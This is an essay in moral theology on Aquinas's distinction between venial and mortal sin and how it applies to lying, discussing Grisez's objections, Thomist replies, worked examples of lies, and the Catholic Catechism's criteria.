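Ignorance makes a mortal sin venial only in some cases. Aquinas considers drunkenness mortal by its nature, but thinks that a man who did not know how strong the wine was is guilty only of drinking too much. If he gets drunk frequently, he cannot use this excuse, because he seems to prefer drunkenness to drinking less. An objector describes a man who does not know that fornication is a mortal sin, and who would have given it up for love of God if he had known. Aquinas denies that this readiness makes the sin venial. If the man could have known better, his ignorance is itself a sin, because he neglected to learn what would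 keep him in God's love. Only ignorance like a madman's excuses him, and then he has not sinned even venially.

### "Outside the law"

Augustine defined sin as a word, deed or desire contrary to the eternal law, God's plan for how things should act. The first objection in question 88 is that all sins are mortal by this definition, since being contrary to the eternal law makes a sin mortal.

Aquinas replies that the word "sin" applies first to mortal sin and only in a derived sense to venial sin, whereas "animal" applies equally to horses and dogs. He compares this with the way "being" applies to a substance, such as a horse, and to an accident, such as the horse's colour. The colour is real, but it exists only as the colour of something, and we understand its existence by reference to the horse's. Augustine's definition therefore fits mortal sin completely and venial sin incompletely.

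Aquinas concludes that a venial sin is outside the law (*praeter legem*) rather than against it (*contra legem*). The sinner neither does what the law prohibits nor omits what it commands, but he fails to observe "the mode of reason that the law intends". In *De Malo*, his disputed questions on evil, Aquinas gives a slightly different reason, which *The Theology of Venial Sin* also cites. A venial sin, he says, departs from the order of the law on some point but does not destroy the law, because it does not destroy love, which is the fullness of the law. In an early work he compares the venial sinner to a traveller who loiters on the road without leaving it.

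A venial lie is completely a lie but only incompletely a sin. This makes it harder to see in what sense Aquinas forbids such lies.

Another objection starts from St Paul's instruction to do everything for the glory of God. Nobody sins for the glory of God, so it seems that every sinner breaks a commandment and sins mortally. Aquinas answers that a commandment to do something, unlike a prohibition, does not bind at every moment. A person keeps this one if he habitually refers himself and all he has to God, even if he does not have God in view in each act. A venial sin prevents only that particular act from being referred to God.

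Aquinas uses the same idea to explain how a venial sinner relates to the thing he wants. Augustine distinguished enjoying something, or clinging to it for its own sake, from using it for a further end. Aquinas says that the venial sinner uses the temporal good and does not enjoy it, because he refers it to God, though "not by an act but by a habit". Aquinas's defenders have had the most trouble with this claim.

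### Why venial sins never add up to a mortal one

Aquinas holds that venial and mortal sins differ in kind, so no number of venial sins adds up to a mortal sin. He writes in the fourth article of question 88 that all the venial sins in the world could not deserve as much punishment as one mortal sin. The punishment for mortal sin lasts forever and includes the loss of the vision of God, and no other punishment compares with that loss. He allows, however, that the punishments for the two kinds of sin are perhaps not out of proportion in the pain of fire.

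Readers who do not believe in eternal punishment will find this unpersuasive, but the claim can also rest on the comparison with reasoning. Just as a student can make any number of mistakes in geometry without rejecting an axiom, a person can go wrong about the means many times without giving up the end.

An objector argues that a curable disease can become incurable, so a venial sin should be able to become mortal. Aquinas answers that a disease is a lasting condition, which can get worse while remaining the same disease. A venial sin is a passing act, so once it is over, nothing is left of it that could change.

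The claim that venial sins do not add up to a mortal sin applies to sins without a mortally sinful purpose behind them, so someone cannot avoid mortal sin by committing a grave wrong in small instalments. If a clerk plans to steal a year's wages from a poor employer by taking a few pence a day, then on Aquinas's principles each theft serves a mortally sinful purpose, and the small sums do not make the thefts venial.

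Aquinas's view that venial sins cannot add up to a mortal one is still hard to accept for personal relationships. A man who slights his friend every week for twenty years may end the friendship, though no single slight was enough to end it. Aquinas would presumably say that the slights led the man to a further choice, at some point, to stop caring about his friend. That is possible, but people often cannot say when they made such a choice, and there may seem to have been no such moment. His account requires one because he holds that only an act of the will can be a mortal sin.

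### How venial sins lead to mortal ones

Venial sins are still dangerous. Aquinas quotes Ecclesiasticus, "He who spurns little things will fall little by little," and describes two ways this happens.

Habit is one way that a sin of a venial type can become mortal. Each act strengthens the disposition to do similar acts, and someone who has a habit takes acting on it as an end. A man who gossips a great deal may come to care so much about gossip that he makes it his last end. His gossiping would then be a mortal sin.

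Venial sin can also dispose a person to mortal sin by removing an obstacle. Aquinas compares this to taking away a column so that the stone it supported falls. A person who regularly ignores the right order in small matters gets used to not submitting his will to it. When he is tempted to something grave, he lacks this restraint and may choose a sin that is mortal by type. The venial and mortal sins need not be alike. For example, years of gossip may leave a man less able to refuse when someone asks him to perjure himself, even though they do not give him a taste for perjury.

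This is consistent with the claim that venial sin leaves charity undiminished, because Aquinas is describing a change in what the person is used to, not a gradual loss of charity. The change does not make mortal sin inevitable. In question 89 he calls venial sin a contingent disposition to mortal sin, which leads to it as hard work sometimes leads to a fever.

An objector argues that if leading to mortal sin made an act a venial sin, good works would be venial sins too, since people become proud of them. Aquinas answers that a good work is only the occasion of the pride, while a venial sin by its own nature inclines a person to mortal sin. The distinction is sound, because vanity about giving to charity is foreign to the giving itself, whereas someone who ignores a small duty is already practising the neglect that he may later extend to a large one.

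### Grisez's objection

The American Catholic theologian Germain Grisez accepted that venial and mortal sins differ in kind but thought that Aquinas had failed to explain how. In his textbook *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), Grisez describes a man who wants a morning paper, has no change, and notices that the vending box is not properly latched. The man realises that taking a paper would be wrong, reflects that the company will hardly be hurt, looks round to check that nobody is watching, and takes one. Grisez stipulates that the man deliberated, fully consented, and had no excuse in mind, such as an intention to pay double next time.

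Catholic moralists would agree that the man's theft is a venial sin. But charity is love of God's goodness, and the theft, like any real evil, is opposed to that goodness. How can he knowingly choose it and still love God? A few theologians have answered that every sin would be mortal if God had not mercifully decreed otherwise. Grisez rejects this answer because it would make avoiding mortal sin an arbitrary test, with no real connection between living well and remaining God's friend. Aquinas's modern defenders agree that the difference must lie in the acts themselves.

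In a later article, Grisez (2008), in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, turned the puzzle into an argument against Aquinas's theory of the last end. With the steps slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Everyone who makes a deliberate choice makes it for the sake of some last end.
2. A person can have only one last end at a time.
3. Someone who loves God and deliberately commits a venial sin still has God as his last end.
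4. So he commits the venial sin for the sake of God.
5. But God cannot be anyone's real reason for sinning.

Grisez thinks Aquinas is committed to the first three steps, but rejects the second himself. His example is a lie told by Miriam, a devout woman whose twin sister, Aarona, has had an abortion and told their mother that the resulting surgery had another cause. The mother suspects something and presses Miriam, who knows the truth. To protect her relationship with her sister, Miriam emails back that she does not know what is going on, telling herself that the lie will displease God but is only a venial sin. When she shops for her family, she ultimately does so for God's sake, even if she is thinking only about groceries. But she cannot be lying for God's sake, since she believes the lie will displease him. Grisez concludes that she is pursuing her relationship with Aarona as a second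 last end.

In a 2001 paper, Grisez had used venial sin and three other examples, and his critics persuaded him that Aquinas could account for the other three. A politician who lives for both power and sexual pleasure, for instance, may treat the two as a single last end. Miriam cannot do this with God and her sister, because for Aquinas the last end of someone living in charity is God alone.

### What a Thomist can reply

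Aquinas would reply that Miriam refers her lie to God by habit. Grisez objects that a habitual commitment to an end explains a choice only if that end is the real reason for the choice, as it is when Miriam buys groceries. *The Theology of Venial Sin* gives a useful distinction from A. J. McNicholl, a Dominican. Someone has a virtual intention of an end if he is not thinking about it but it still moves him to act. He has a habitual intention if he has never withdrawn his decision to pursue the end, though it is not moving him now. Miriam has a virtual intention of serving God when she shops, but only a habitual one when she lies. The Thomist can therefore agree that she does not lie for God's sake, while holding that she has not withdrawn her commitment to God.

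This explains how charity survives, but not what end the lie serves. McNicholl answers that the venial sinner wants to be happier in a vague way, without connecting this happiness to God or to any other definite good. Scott MacDonald, one of Grisez's critics, also thought that the single last end in Aquinas is something general, such as happiness or living well. Grisez replies that Aquinas has definite ends in mind, since his example is gluttons, whose last end is the pleasures of the belly. Grisez seems to be right about the text.

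Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what "last end" means. For Grisez, a last end is anything that a person seeks for its own sake in a given choice, so Miriam has two. For Aquinas, it is what someone takes to be the complete good, and Miriam does not think that peace with her sister would leave her nothing more to desire. In this sense she has only one last end, but then the first step of the argument is doubtful, because she does not seem to be lying for the sake of any complete good. A Thomist probably has to qualify that step and allow that people sometimes act for lesser goods without directing them to their last end. The traveller who loiters, for example, does not do so in order to arrive, but he has not chosen a new destination either. Qualifying the step would weaken Aquinas's theory of happiness, but the distinction between mortal and venial sin would survive.

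Something about the act has to make Miriam's lie a venial sin. The fact that she would not have lied if she had thought the lie a mortal sin does not explain why it is venial, because it presupposes the distinction between the two. She was willing to lie because she already believed that the lie was venial.

Grisez also argues in *Christian Moral Principles* that saying venial sins disorder only the means explains nothing, because mortal sins disorder the means too. The newspaper thief acts unfairly, and charity requires fairness to others. Grisez also finds it implausible that the thief acts merely outside the law rather than against it, since the rule against theft surely forbids taking the paper. If a defender answers that Aquinas means only the law of charity, Grisez thinks the explanation becomes empty, because it amounts only to the claim that sins compatible with charity are not contrary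 to charity.

He is right that "outside the law" adds little on that reading. But the Thomist can give the idea of compatibility some content by thinking of charity as a friendship. A man who takes a biscuit from his friend's cupboard without asking has done something he shouldn't, but they are still friends. If he empties his friend's bank account, he has treated him as no friend would. We judge such cases by what the act does to the relationship, without needing a rule that fixes the exact sum. Grisez grants that it makes sense to call killing and adultery grave because of what they do to relationships between people, and white lies venial because they have no such effect.

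The friendship reply is weaker for some other acts that Catholic teaching counts as grave. Grisez mentions suicide, killing a willing person out of mercy, and sexual acts between consenting unmarried adults, none of which obviously violates religion or justice. Conversely, gossip without malice and the forming of cliques can do considerable damage to a community, but moralists do not usually consider them grave. The Carmelites of Salamanca, in their well-known commentary on Aquinas, held that some sins not directly contrary to charity are still mortal, because God in his wisdom strictly forbids them and whoever loves God does what he wills. This explains why such acts count as grave, but it makes their gravity depend on how strictly God forbids them, which brings back part of the view that Grisez and the modern Thomists both reject.

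Grisez's own solution, summarised in *Christian Moral Principles*, is that grave matter is whatever conflicts with the commitment of faith and with living as a member of the Church. This fits the traditional list better than Aquinas's account does, partly because Grisez holds that whatever the Church firmly teaches to be grave does conflict with living faith. For the same reason, it does little to explain why the Church classes an act as grave. Aquinas's test, whether an act is contrary to the love of God or neighbour, is less complete, but a person can apply it to an unfamiliar case without consulting a list.

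## Three ways a lie can be contrary to charity

Aquinas applies that test to lying in the fourth article of question 110, where he asks whether every lie is a mortal sin. He answers that a lie is mortal if it is contrary to charity and venial otherwise. A lie can be contrary to charity in itself, because of what it is about; in its end, because the liar means to injure God or a neighbour; or incidentally, because it gives scandal or does some other damage.

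### Subject matter, purpose and effects

Aquinas first considers whether a lie is contrary to charity because of what it is about. A lie about God hides or corrupts God's truth. In *Lying* Aquinas calls it a very serious mortal sin, because it offends against faith and religion (the virtue of giving God due worship) as well as charity. A lie about something the hearer needs to know for his own good, such as a matter of learning or morals, is also mortal, because the false opinion itself injures him. A lie about something that makes no difference to the hearer, such as particular facts that do not concern him, does him no harm and is not mortal in itself.

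Aquinas can therefore say that a false belief is sometimes an injury without classing every deceptive lie as mischievous. A lie is mischievous because of the liar's intention, but a lie about matters that affect the hearer's good injures him regardless of that intention.

The second ground is the liar's purpose. A lie told to injure God is always a mortal sin, and so is one told to injure a neighbour in his person, possessions or good name. The liar need not succeed, since Aquinas holds that merely intending a mortal sin is itself a mortal sin. If the purpose is a little amusement or a neighbour's advantage, the lie is not mortal on this ground.

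A lie can also be contrary to charity because of its consequences. Aquinas's only example is a man who lies in public despite the danger of scandal. His question on scandal (II-II q.43) explains why this could be mortal. Giving scandal through a small indiscretion may be venial, but a man sins mortally if he thinks so little of his neighbour's salvation that he will not give up what he likes for its sake.

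### Eight lies

The table applies the three grounds to eight lies. It assumes that the speakers know what they are doing and have had time to deliberate.

| Lie | Subject matter | Purpose | Scandal or damage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest praises a dull dinner | Of no consequence | To please the host | None | Venial |
| A man tells a friend who has swindled a customer that he did nothing wrong | Morals, on which the friend needs a true opinion | To console him | The friend may do it again | Mortal |
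| A doctor tells a dying patient that he will recover | Something the patient needs to know | To comfort him | The patient may die unprepared | Mortal, on the likeliest reading |
| A witness swears to a false alibi for a guilty friend | Something the court needs to know | To save the friend from punishment | The victim gets no justice | Mortal, and the oath alone would make it so |
| A woman spreads a slander that nobody believes | A neighbour's character | To ruin the neighbour's name | None | Mortal |
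| A preacher invents a miracle to strengthen his hearers' faith | God | To help them | They may lose their faith if they find out | Mortal |
| An uncle amuses his nephews with invented tales of his burglaries, though he sees that they mean to copy him | His own past, of no consequence to them | To amuse | Scandal | Mortal |
| The man in 1942 tells the searchers that nobody is hiding in his house | Something they would use only to do murder | To save the family | None | Venial |

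The guest and the consoling friend both say something pleasant out of kindness, but one lie is venial and the other mortal. Aquinas draws the same distinction for flattery (II-II q.115), on nearly the same three grounds. Flattery is contrary to charity by its matter if the flatterer praises a sin, by its intention if he flatters someone to hurt him, and by occasion if his praise leads the other person into sin. Flattery that comes only from wanting to please is venial.

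The slander shows that the grounds are independent. Nobody believes the woman and her neighbour's reputation does not suffer, but the lie is still contrary to charity because she meant to ruin that reputation. If she had known that nobody would believe her, she would still have lied, since on Brower's reading Aquinas requires only the assertion of a falsehood. But she could hardly have intended to damage her neighbour's reputation. She might have intended an insult, which Aquinas treats as a different sin, and its gravity would depend on how deeply she meant to wound.

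The false alibi is more complicated, because the lie comes with other wrongs. Lombard, in *Sentences* III.39, defines perjury as a lie confirmed by an oath. Aquinas holds that perjury is always mortal, because it treats God as a witness to something false. In his question on false witnesses (II-II q.70), he finds two wrongs in false evidence besides perjury. These are the injustice, which is mortal by type, and the falsehood itself, which is not always mortal. If the friend's defender had told the same story to an inquisitive neighbour with no stake in the case, he would probably have sinned only venially.

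A witness who honestly mistakes the date has not lied. But Lombard reports that some people thought the witness could still be guilty of perjury, because Jerome had said that a proper oath needs truth, judgement and justice, and this oath lacks truth.

### Officious lies that are mortal

The friend, the doctor and the preacher all lie to help, so their lies are officious. If these lies are also mortal sins, the line between mortal and venial does not simply follow the division into officious, jocose and mischievous lies.

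Parts of the article seem to say the opposite. Relying on Augustine and the gloss on Psalm 5, Aquinas infers that jocose and officious lies are not mortal and that the psalm threatens only mischievous liars. He also says that an officious or jocose lie is not mortal in people of perfect virtue, except perhaps incidentally, through scandal. The only exception he makes there based on subject matter is for judges and teachers, who sin mortally if they lie about matters their office binds them to safeguard.

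Aquinas's own answer is more careful. He says that a lie with a harmless purpose is not mortal, but adds the qualification "considered under this aspect", as the older English translation, *The Summa Theologica* (1947), puts it. A good purpose therefore keeps a lie from being mortal only with respect to its purpose. A preacher who invents a miracle with good intentions has still corrupted God's truth, and nothing in Aquinas's discussion of subject matter excuses him.

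The conflict may be mostly about terminology. Augustine's officious lies by definition harm no one, and Aquinas places lies in religious teaching among the mischievous ones, as lies against God. On this usage the preacher's lie is not officious. But Aquinas introduces the three kinds as a division by intended end, and by that standard the lie is officious, because the preacher is trying to help. Either way his lie is a mortal sin, which his good intention can only make less grave. The medieval handbook entry published by Dallas Medieval Texts holds that only the mischievous lie is mortal, which is true only if "mischievous" covers every lie that injures God or a neighbour, not just lies told in order to injure.

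How many kindly lies are mortal depends on how much counts as "something the knowledge of which affects a man's good". Aquinas mentions learning and morals as things that count, and facts that do not concern the hearer as things that don't. Most lies are about things in between, which concern the hearer but are neither learning nor morals, such as whether his car's brakes work or whether his wife is in debt. On a narrow reading, the subject matter is grave only if the liar misleads someone about a branch of knowledge or about right and wrong. The 1947 translation has "moral conduct" where the newer one has "moral formation", which sounds more like teaching.

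The broad reading is better because both translations present learning and morals as examples, and Aquinas's reason applies beyond them. A man who wrongly believes that his brakes work is harmed more by his error than a student who wrongly believes that whales are fish.

On the broad reading, the doctor's lie is very probably mortal. A dying man needs to know that he is dying, and a medieval Christian needed to know it more than almost anything else, because he should confess his sins. The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 ordered physicians, before treating the sick, to urge them to send for a priest. A patient today may not want a priest, but he may want to make a will or see his daughter. If nothing depends on the truth, the lie is venial, as when a doctor tells a nervous patient that a minor operation never goes wrong, though it does once in a million times.

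Even on the broad reading, the lie told by the man at the door in 1942 is not contrary to charity toward the searchers. They are very interested in whether anyone is hiding in his house, but Aquinas refers to the hearer's good, not to his interest or curiosity. Finding the family would help the searchers commit murder, and on Aquinas's view that would harm them more gravely than going home with a false opinion. Their ignorance deprives them of nothing good for them. The same reasoning applies to the Hebrew midwives' lie, though it certainly concerned Pharaoh.

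An objector in the fourth article argues that even the midwives sinned mortally. Pope Gregory had written that their lie reduced the eternal reward their kindness might have earned to an earthly one, and only mortal sin destroys an eternal reward. Aquinas again separates the lie from the midwives' goodwill and fear of God, which deserved an eternal reward, and he cites Jerome's view that the houses God built for them were spiritual. The outward act of lying could not merit anything eternal, though perhaps it was compatible with some temporal reward. Aquinas says Gregory did not mean that the lie took away a reward they had already earned. His account of venial sin requires this reading, because a venial lie leaves charity in place and so cannot cancel what charity has merited, but it is less clear that this is what Gregory meant.

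### Harm too small to matter

Suppose a man dislikes a colleague and tells him that a play starts at eight, when it starts at ten to eight, hoping that he will miss the opening scene. The lie is mischievous because the man means to harm his neighbour. In question 110 Aquinas sets no minimum amount of harm, so he seems to imply that this lie is a mortal sin and deserves eternal punishment, even though the intended harm is only missing ten minutes of a play.

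Later writers softened Aquinas's position on harmful lies. *The Catechism of the Summa*, a question-and-answer digest that Musings of an Old Curmudgeon reprinted in 2020, says that the harmful lie is always mortal "unless the injury done is only slight". It cites the fourth article, which contains no such exception. A summary of question 110 published by the Catholic Treasury Network says only that a malicious lie may be mortal. Egerton, writing in Thinking Faith, a Jesuit online journal, says Aquinas distinguishes lies that do serious harm from lies that do not.

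They could appeal to what Aquinas says about petty theft. In the question on theft (II-II q.66), an objector argues that it would be absurd to punish a man with eternal death for stealing a needle or a quill. Aquinas answers that reason treats a tiny thing as if it were nothing, so the owner does not think he has been harmed, and the person who takes it can presume that the owner would not object. Such a theft need not be mortal. He explains small injustices in general the same way (II-II q.59), saying that someone who takes another man's apple has not done a complete injustice, because the owner probably does not mind.

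This works well for lies that do a small harm the liar does not care about. A boy who tells his sister that the biscuits are finished, so that he can have the last one, can presume that she would not much mind. It does not fit the man with the theatre ticket, who cannot presume that his colleague would not mind, because he lies in the hope that his colleague will. Aquinas adds, in the reply on petty theft, that if the thief intends to harm his neighbour, there can be mortal sin even in the smallest things, as there can be in thought alone. On this evidence, mischievous lies are the ones that the excuse for trifles does not cover.

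Three considerations still favour the later writers. First, Aquinas says only that there *can* be mortal sin in such cases. Second, in the fourth article he uses "always" for lies told to injure God, but not for lies told to injure a neighbour. Third, when he discusses how anger becomes mortal, he treats the wish to annoy someone slightly with a joking remark as venial, though it is a wish to cause a neighbour some displeasure.

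The small harm is probably best read as evidence of what the liar wanted, not as an excuse. A man who wants his colleague to miss ten minutes of a play, and would be sorry if the colleague broke a leg on the way, wishes him very little evil. He can still love him as a neighbour, just as a friend can play a petty trick. Another man might hate his colleague, wish him ruined, and tell the same lie only because it is the worst he can manage. His sin is mortal by Aquinas's principles, and a manual that classifies lies only by the size of the injury would misclassify it.

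Neither Aquinas nor the manuals set the amount of harm that makes a lie a mortal sin. An exact threshold would be odd, because the same loss can be trivial to a rich man and serious to a poor one.

### False witness against a neighbour

The Ten Commandments give an apparently simple argument that every lie is a mortal sin. Breaking a commandment is a mortal sin, and lying breaks the commandment "Thou shalt not bear false witness against thy neighbour".

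Aquinas denies that every lie breaks the commandment against false witness. In *Lying* he argues that all ten commandments serve the love of God and neighbour, so a lie is contrary to a commandment only as far as it is contrary to that love. He thinks this is why the commandment expressly forbids false testimony *against one's neighbour*, not false statements in general. A guest who falsely praises the dinner, for example, has not said anything against his host.

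Before Aquinas, Peter Lombard had reported that some people thought the commandment forbids only lies that hurt the person concerned, since otherwise Scripture would have no reason to add "against thy neighbour". But Hugh Ripelin, quoted in a note to the handbook entry from Dallas Medieval Texts, held that the commandment forbids every kind of lie.

Aquinas sounded more like Hugh when he preached on the same commandment in Naples during Lent in 1273. According to a contemporary quoted by Patheos, almost the whole city came to hear these sermons every day. In the sermon on this commandment, Aquinas says that it prohibits every lie, and he quotes Ecclesiasticus, "Be not willing to make any manner of lie", which he also uses in the *Summa* to show that every lie is a sin.

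The two statements can be reconciled. In his treatment of the Old Law (I-II q.100), Aquinas says that other moral precepts are additions to the ten and reduce to them, and he attaches the general prohibition of lying to the commandment against false witness. The commandment directly forbids the worst case, and the lesser cases come under it by extension. A preacher telling a crowd not to lie could leave out that step, but the argument in the fourth article needs it. If the commandment directly forbade the guest's compliment, Aquinas would have to call the compliment a mortal sin.

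Another objection in the article starts from trust. Augustine wrote that every liar breaks faith, because he wants his hearer's trust without keeping faith in return, and that whoever breaks faith is guilty of iniquity. Iniquity sounds too strong a word for a venial sin. Aquinas answers that in a broad sense it fits any sin, since even a venial sin falls outside the balance that justice requires. He does not dispute that small lies break faith, only that every breach of faith destroys love. His view seems right about ordinary life, where people forgive many small lies from friends they continue to trust.

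### The *Sentences* commentary and the quodlibet

Aquinas had discussed lying at least twice before he wrote question 110. In the 1250s, as a young theologian in Paris, he commented on Lombard's *Sentences*. Chen (2023), in *Augustine, Aristotle, and Franciscans on lying*, explains that such commentaries were part of the theology curriculum, and that theologians discussed lies under Distinction 38 of the third book. Most scholastic writers knew Augustine's views on lying through the passages Lombard had selected. Chen points out that in the *Summa* Aquinas still attributes a definition from *De Mendacio* to Augustine's other treatise on lying.

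By the time of the *Summa*, Aquinas treats malice as one of three ways in which a lie can be contrary to charity, and the preacher who invents a miracle can sin mortally without malice. A theologian who had only Lombard's selection would naturally conclude that malice is what makes a lie mortal. Lombard gives the rule that every lie is a sin, and supports it with a passage of Augustine on the duty to say what one thinks, whether it is true or one only believes it to be. He also gives a list of three kinds of lie, taken from Augustine on Psalm 5, in which the lie of "malice and duplicity" is the one to avoid above all.

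Aquinas's eighth quodlibet dates from the later 1250s. A quodlibet was a public debate, held before Christmas or Easter, at which members of the audience could raise any question they liked. The contents of a 1593 Venice printing of his disputed questions, *Divi Thomae Aqvinatis Doctoris Angelici Opera Omnia*, list an article on whether every lie is a sin, followed by one on whether a person who intends to sin mortally thereby sins mortally. The *Summa* later brings the two subjects together in question 110. The third article is on whether every lie is a sin, and in the fourth Aquinas uses the principle that intending a mortal sin is itself mortal to explain why a harmful lie is grave even if it fails.

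The principle has an awkward consequence for a scrupulous woman who believes that all lies are mortal but praises a dull dinner anyway. Her compliment is a venial type of lie, but she has chosen what she takes to be a complete break with God. Aquinas teaches elsewhere (I-II q.19) that a will which goes against a mistaken conscience is bad, so on his principles she seems worse off than a guest with a laxer education who says the same words. Grisez's Miriam, by contrast, lied because she was sure that the lie was venial.

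### The modern Catechism

According to section 2484 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching first published in 1992, the gravity of a lie depends on the nature of the truth it deforms, the circumstances, the liar's intentions, and the harm to its victims. The nature of the truth, the intentions and the harm correspond closely to Aquinas's subject matter, end and resulting damage. The section adds that a lie that is in itself only a venial sin becomes mortal when it does "grave injury to the virtues of justice and charity".

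Requiring a grave injury leads to the same conclusion as the manuals in the case of the theatre ticket. A lie that makes someone miss ten minutes of a play does no grave injury to either virtue, at least if the liar intended no greater harm.

The two accounts differ in other respects. Aquinas gives three grounds, each of which is enough to make a lie mortal, whereas a reader of section 2484 of the Catechism has to form an overall judgement from four factors without knowing how they combine. The Catechism's approach is more flexible and harder to misapply by seizing on one feature of a case. Aquinas's is easier to check, because anyone who thinks a lie is mortal has to say which ground makes it so. Aquinas also names scandal, which the Catechism covers under the fifth commandment.

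"Circumstances" is also a wider word than Aquinas would have used. He thinks a circumstance makes a venial sin mortal only by adding a new kind of wrong, as an oath does when it turns a lie into perjury. Under section 2484, several circumstances could together make a lie grave even if none would do so alone.

The two accounts also use the phrase "in itself" differently. Section 2484 seems to imply that a lie in itself is venial and that something further makes it mortal, although the sentence could apply only to lies that are venial in themselves. For Aquinas, some lies are mortal in themselves, apart from the liar's purpose or the results. A theologian who follows him can say at once that inventing a miracle is a grave matter. One who starts from section 2484 would begin with the nature of the truth the lie deforms and probably reach the same verdict, but would also have to consider that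 the preacher meant well and, as far as he could tell, had harmed nobody.

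## How intention, foresight and the speaker's office change the blame

Section 2484 lists the liar's intentions and the harm to his victims as separate factors, but Aquinas connects them. How much a harm adds to a liar's blame depends on whether he wanted it, accepted it or never thought of it, so two people can tell the same lie with the same result and deserve very different blame.

### Harm that never happens

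A woman whose slander nobody believes has still sinned mortally, because her will was complete when she spoke. Aquinas explains (I-II q.20) that a person's will is complete if he would act given the chance, and that being unable to act does not reduce his punishment. A man who thinks of slandering a rival and drops the idea does not have a complete will.

It follows that two women who spread the same slander for the same purpose are equally guilty, even if the town believes one and laughs at the other. Many people would blame the successful slanderer more. Aquinas can explain part of that reaction, because he teaches (II-II q.62) that someone who has destroyed another person's good name by lying must restore it by admitting the lie, and the successful slanderer has far more to put right. The rest of the reaction is harder to justify, since the women otherwise differ only in how gullible their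 neighbours are.

The liar's state of mind can also lessen the blame. *Elements of Moral Theology*, a Jacques Maritain Center textbook that closely paraphrases the *Summa*, states that whatever weakens a person's judgement or freedom, such as ignorance or fear, makes the sin smaller. Passion that comes before the decision lessens the sin, because the temptation was greater, but passion that comes after it can be a sign of how strongly the person wills what he has chosen. If an angry employer asks a clerk to say who left the safe open, and the clerk panics and falsely names a colleague, he deserves less blame than a clerk who decides at noon to accuse the colleague and works himself into a rage by evening. But fear makes such a lie venial only if it leaves the clerk no room to deliberate.

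### One lie in three versions

In question 73 of I-II, Aquinas asks how much the harm a sin causes adds to its gravity. His answer depends on whether the sinner intended the harm, foresaw it without intending it, or did neither. The English text is *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm*, from CCEL, an online library of Christian writings.

Suppose a headmaster calls at a house and asks for Ruth. Her sister Clara says Ruth is away for the week, although Ruth is upstairs. The headmaster has come to offer Ruth a teaching post that he must fill by evening, so he gives it to somebody else.

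In one version, Clara knows why he has come, envies her sister and wants her to lose the post. She therefore intends the harm, and Aquinas says that the size of an intended harm aggravates the sin directly, as it does for a murderer or a thief. Her lie is mischievous, and it is mortal because losing a livelihood is a serious injury.

In another version, Clara knows why he has come and would be glad for Ruth to have the post, but she needs a fourth player for cards that week. Aquinas's example of harm that is foreseen but not intended is a man who takes a short cut through a field on his way to commit fornication, knowing that he is trampling the crops. The damage makes his sin worse indirectly, because his readiness to cause it, though he would not choose it for its own sake, shows how strongly his will inclines to the sin. This Clara never wanted Ruth to lose the post, and she deserves less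 blame than the envious Clara. Her lie is still probably mortal. In question 110, Aquinas counts damage that results from a lie among the things that can make it contrary to charity, and Clara shows little care for her sister by giving up Ruth's livelihood for a week of cards.

In the last version, Clara takes the headmaster for a salesman and wants to let Ruth sleep. She neither foresees nor intends the loss, which is connected with her lie only by accident, so it does not aggravate the sin directly. But Aquinas adds that a person doing something unlawful deserves punishment for its bad results if he neglected to consider what harm might follow. Since Aquinas thinks every lie is unlawful, this applies even to a kind one. Clara is to blame for not asking the caller what he wanted. Her fault is small if he looked like a salesman and larger if he was holding a letter addressed to Ruth.

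Immanuel Kant was harsher than Aquinas. In an essay of 1797, he imagined a man who lies to a murderer, saying that his friend is not at home. Unknown to the man, the friend has slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held the liar responsible for the death, however well he meant. Aquinas would hold him responsible only as far as he had been careless, which seems fairer to someone who had seconds to decide.

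The explanation of why foreseen harm makes a sin worse does not fit liars who want something good. The man who hides a family and sends the searchers to his neighbour's barn expects them to break down the door. His willingness to accept this shows how much he wants to save the family, which is not an inclination to sin. Aquinas does not discuss such a case in question 73, but by his own reasoning the broken door should count much less against the man than the lost post does against the card player.

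### Harm that belongs to the act

Harm that follows from a sin itself can aggravate the sin directly, even if the sinner neither intended nor foresaw it. Aquinas's example is a notorious fornicator whose conduct scandalises many people. Ruth's lost post is a different kind of harm, because a lie about who is at home does not normally cost anyone a job. But a lie does tend to produce a false belief. On this principle, if the false belief is itself an injury, the liar cannot excuse himself by saying he did not foresee it. If a man jokingly tells a feverish friend that a poisonous berry cures fevers, he is to blame for the friend's belief even if he assumed the friend would laugh.

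For Aquinas, harm that a sinner brings on himself does not generally make his sin graver. A murderer who slips and hurts his foot while running after his victim has not sinned more gravely because of the injury. Some harms to the sinner do follow from the sin, as when a liar's friends stop believing him. But Aquinas says that in such cases the gravity of the sin explains the harm, not the other way round. Losing more friends than he expected does not make the liar's lie worse. Aquinas makes an exception for someone who knows the penalty and sins anyway, since despising a greater punishment makes the sin greater.

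Aquinas also measures a sin mainly by how disordered the act is, not by how much harm it does. Harm makes a sin worse only to the extent that it makes the act more disordered, and some of the most disordered acts are sins against God, whom nobody can injure. The preacher's invented miracle can therefore be a graver sin than a swindle that ruins a family.

Aquinas denies that leading someone into sin is simply a worse injury than killing him. An objector argues that grace is worth more than bodily life, so a man who seduces a woman should sin more gravely than a murderer. Aquinas replies that the seducer wants pleasure, not harm, and that no one can be the sufficient cause of another person's spiritual death, because nobody dies spiritually except by his own will. The uncle whose burglary stories tempt his nephews to steal is therefore guilty of scandal, but the nephews' thefts are also their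 own doing. A liar is less to blame for harm that depends on another person's free choice than for harm he causes by himself.

### When a circumstance changes the kind of act

Many facts about a lie change only the amount of blame, not the kind of sin. A miser keeps his money when and where he should not, and keeps too much of it, but he commits one kind of sin because he does all this from a single desire for wealth. The Jacques Maritain Center gives this as the general rule for circumstances. Likewise, a boaster who exaggerates too often and on unsuitable occasions, such as funerals, commits one kind of sin if he does it all from vanity.

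No amount of this sort of aggravation makes a venial sin mortal, since only an added wrong of another kind can do that. Aquinas says in *Mortal Sin and Venial Sin* that a fact that adds such a wrong stops being a circumstance and helps determine the kind of act.

For Aquinas, a false oath turns a jocose lie into a mortal sin. An angler who claims that a pike towed his boat across the lake is telling at most a jocose lie, but if he swears by God that it is true, he commits perjury. In CCEL's *Whether all perjury is a mortal sin*, an objector suggests that a false oath sworn in fun cannot be mortal. Aquinas answers that the joker is irreverent to God, and in a way more so than someone who swears falsely in earnest. Even a good action becomes a mortal sin when done out of contempt for God, and perjury by its nature implies such contempt.

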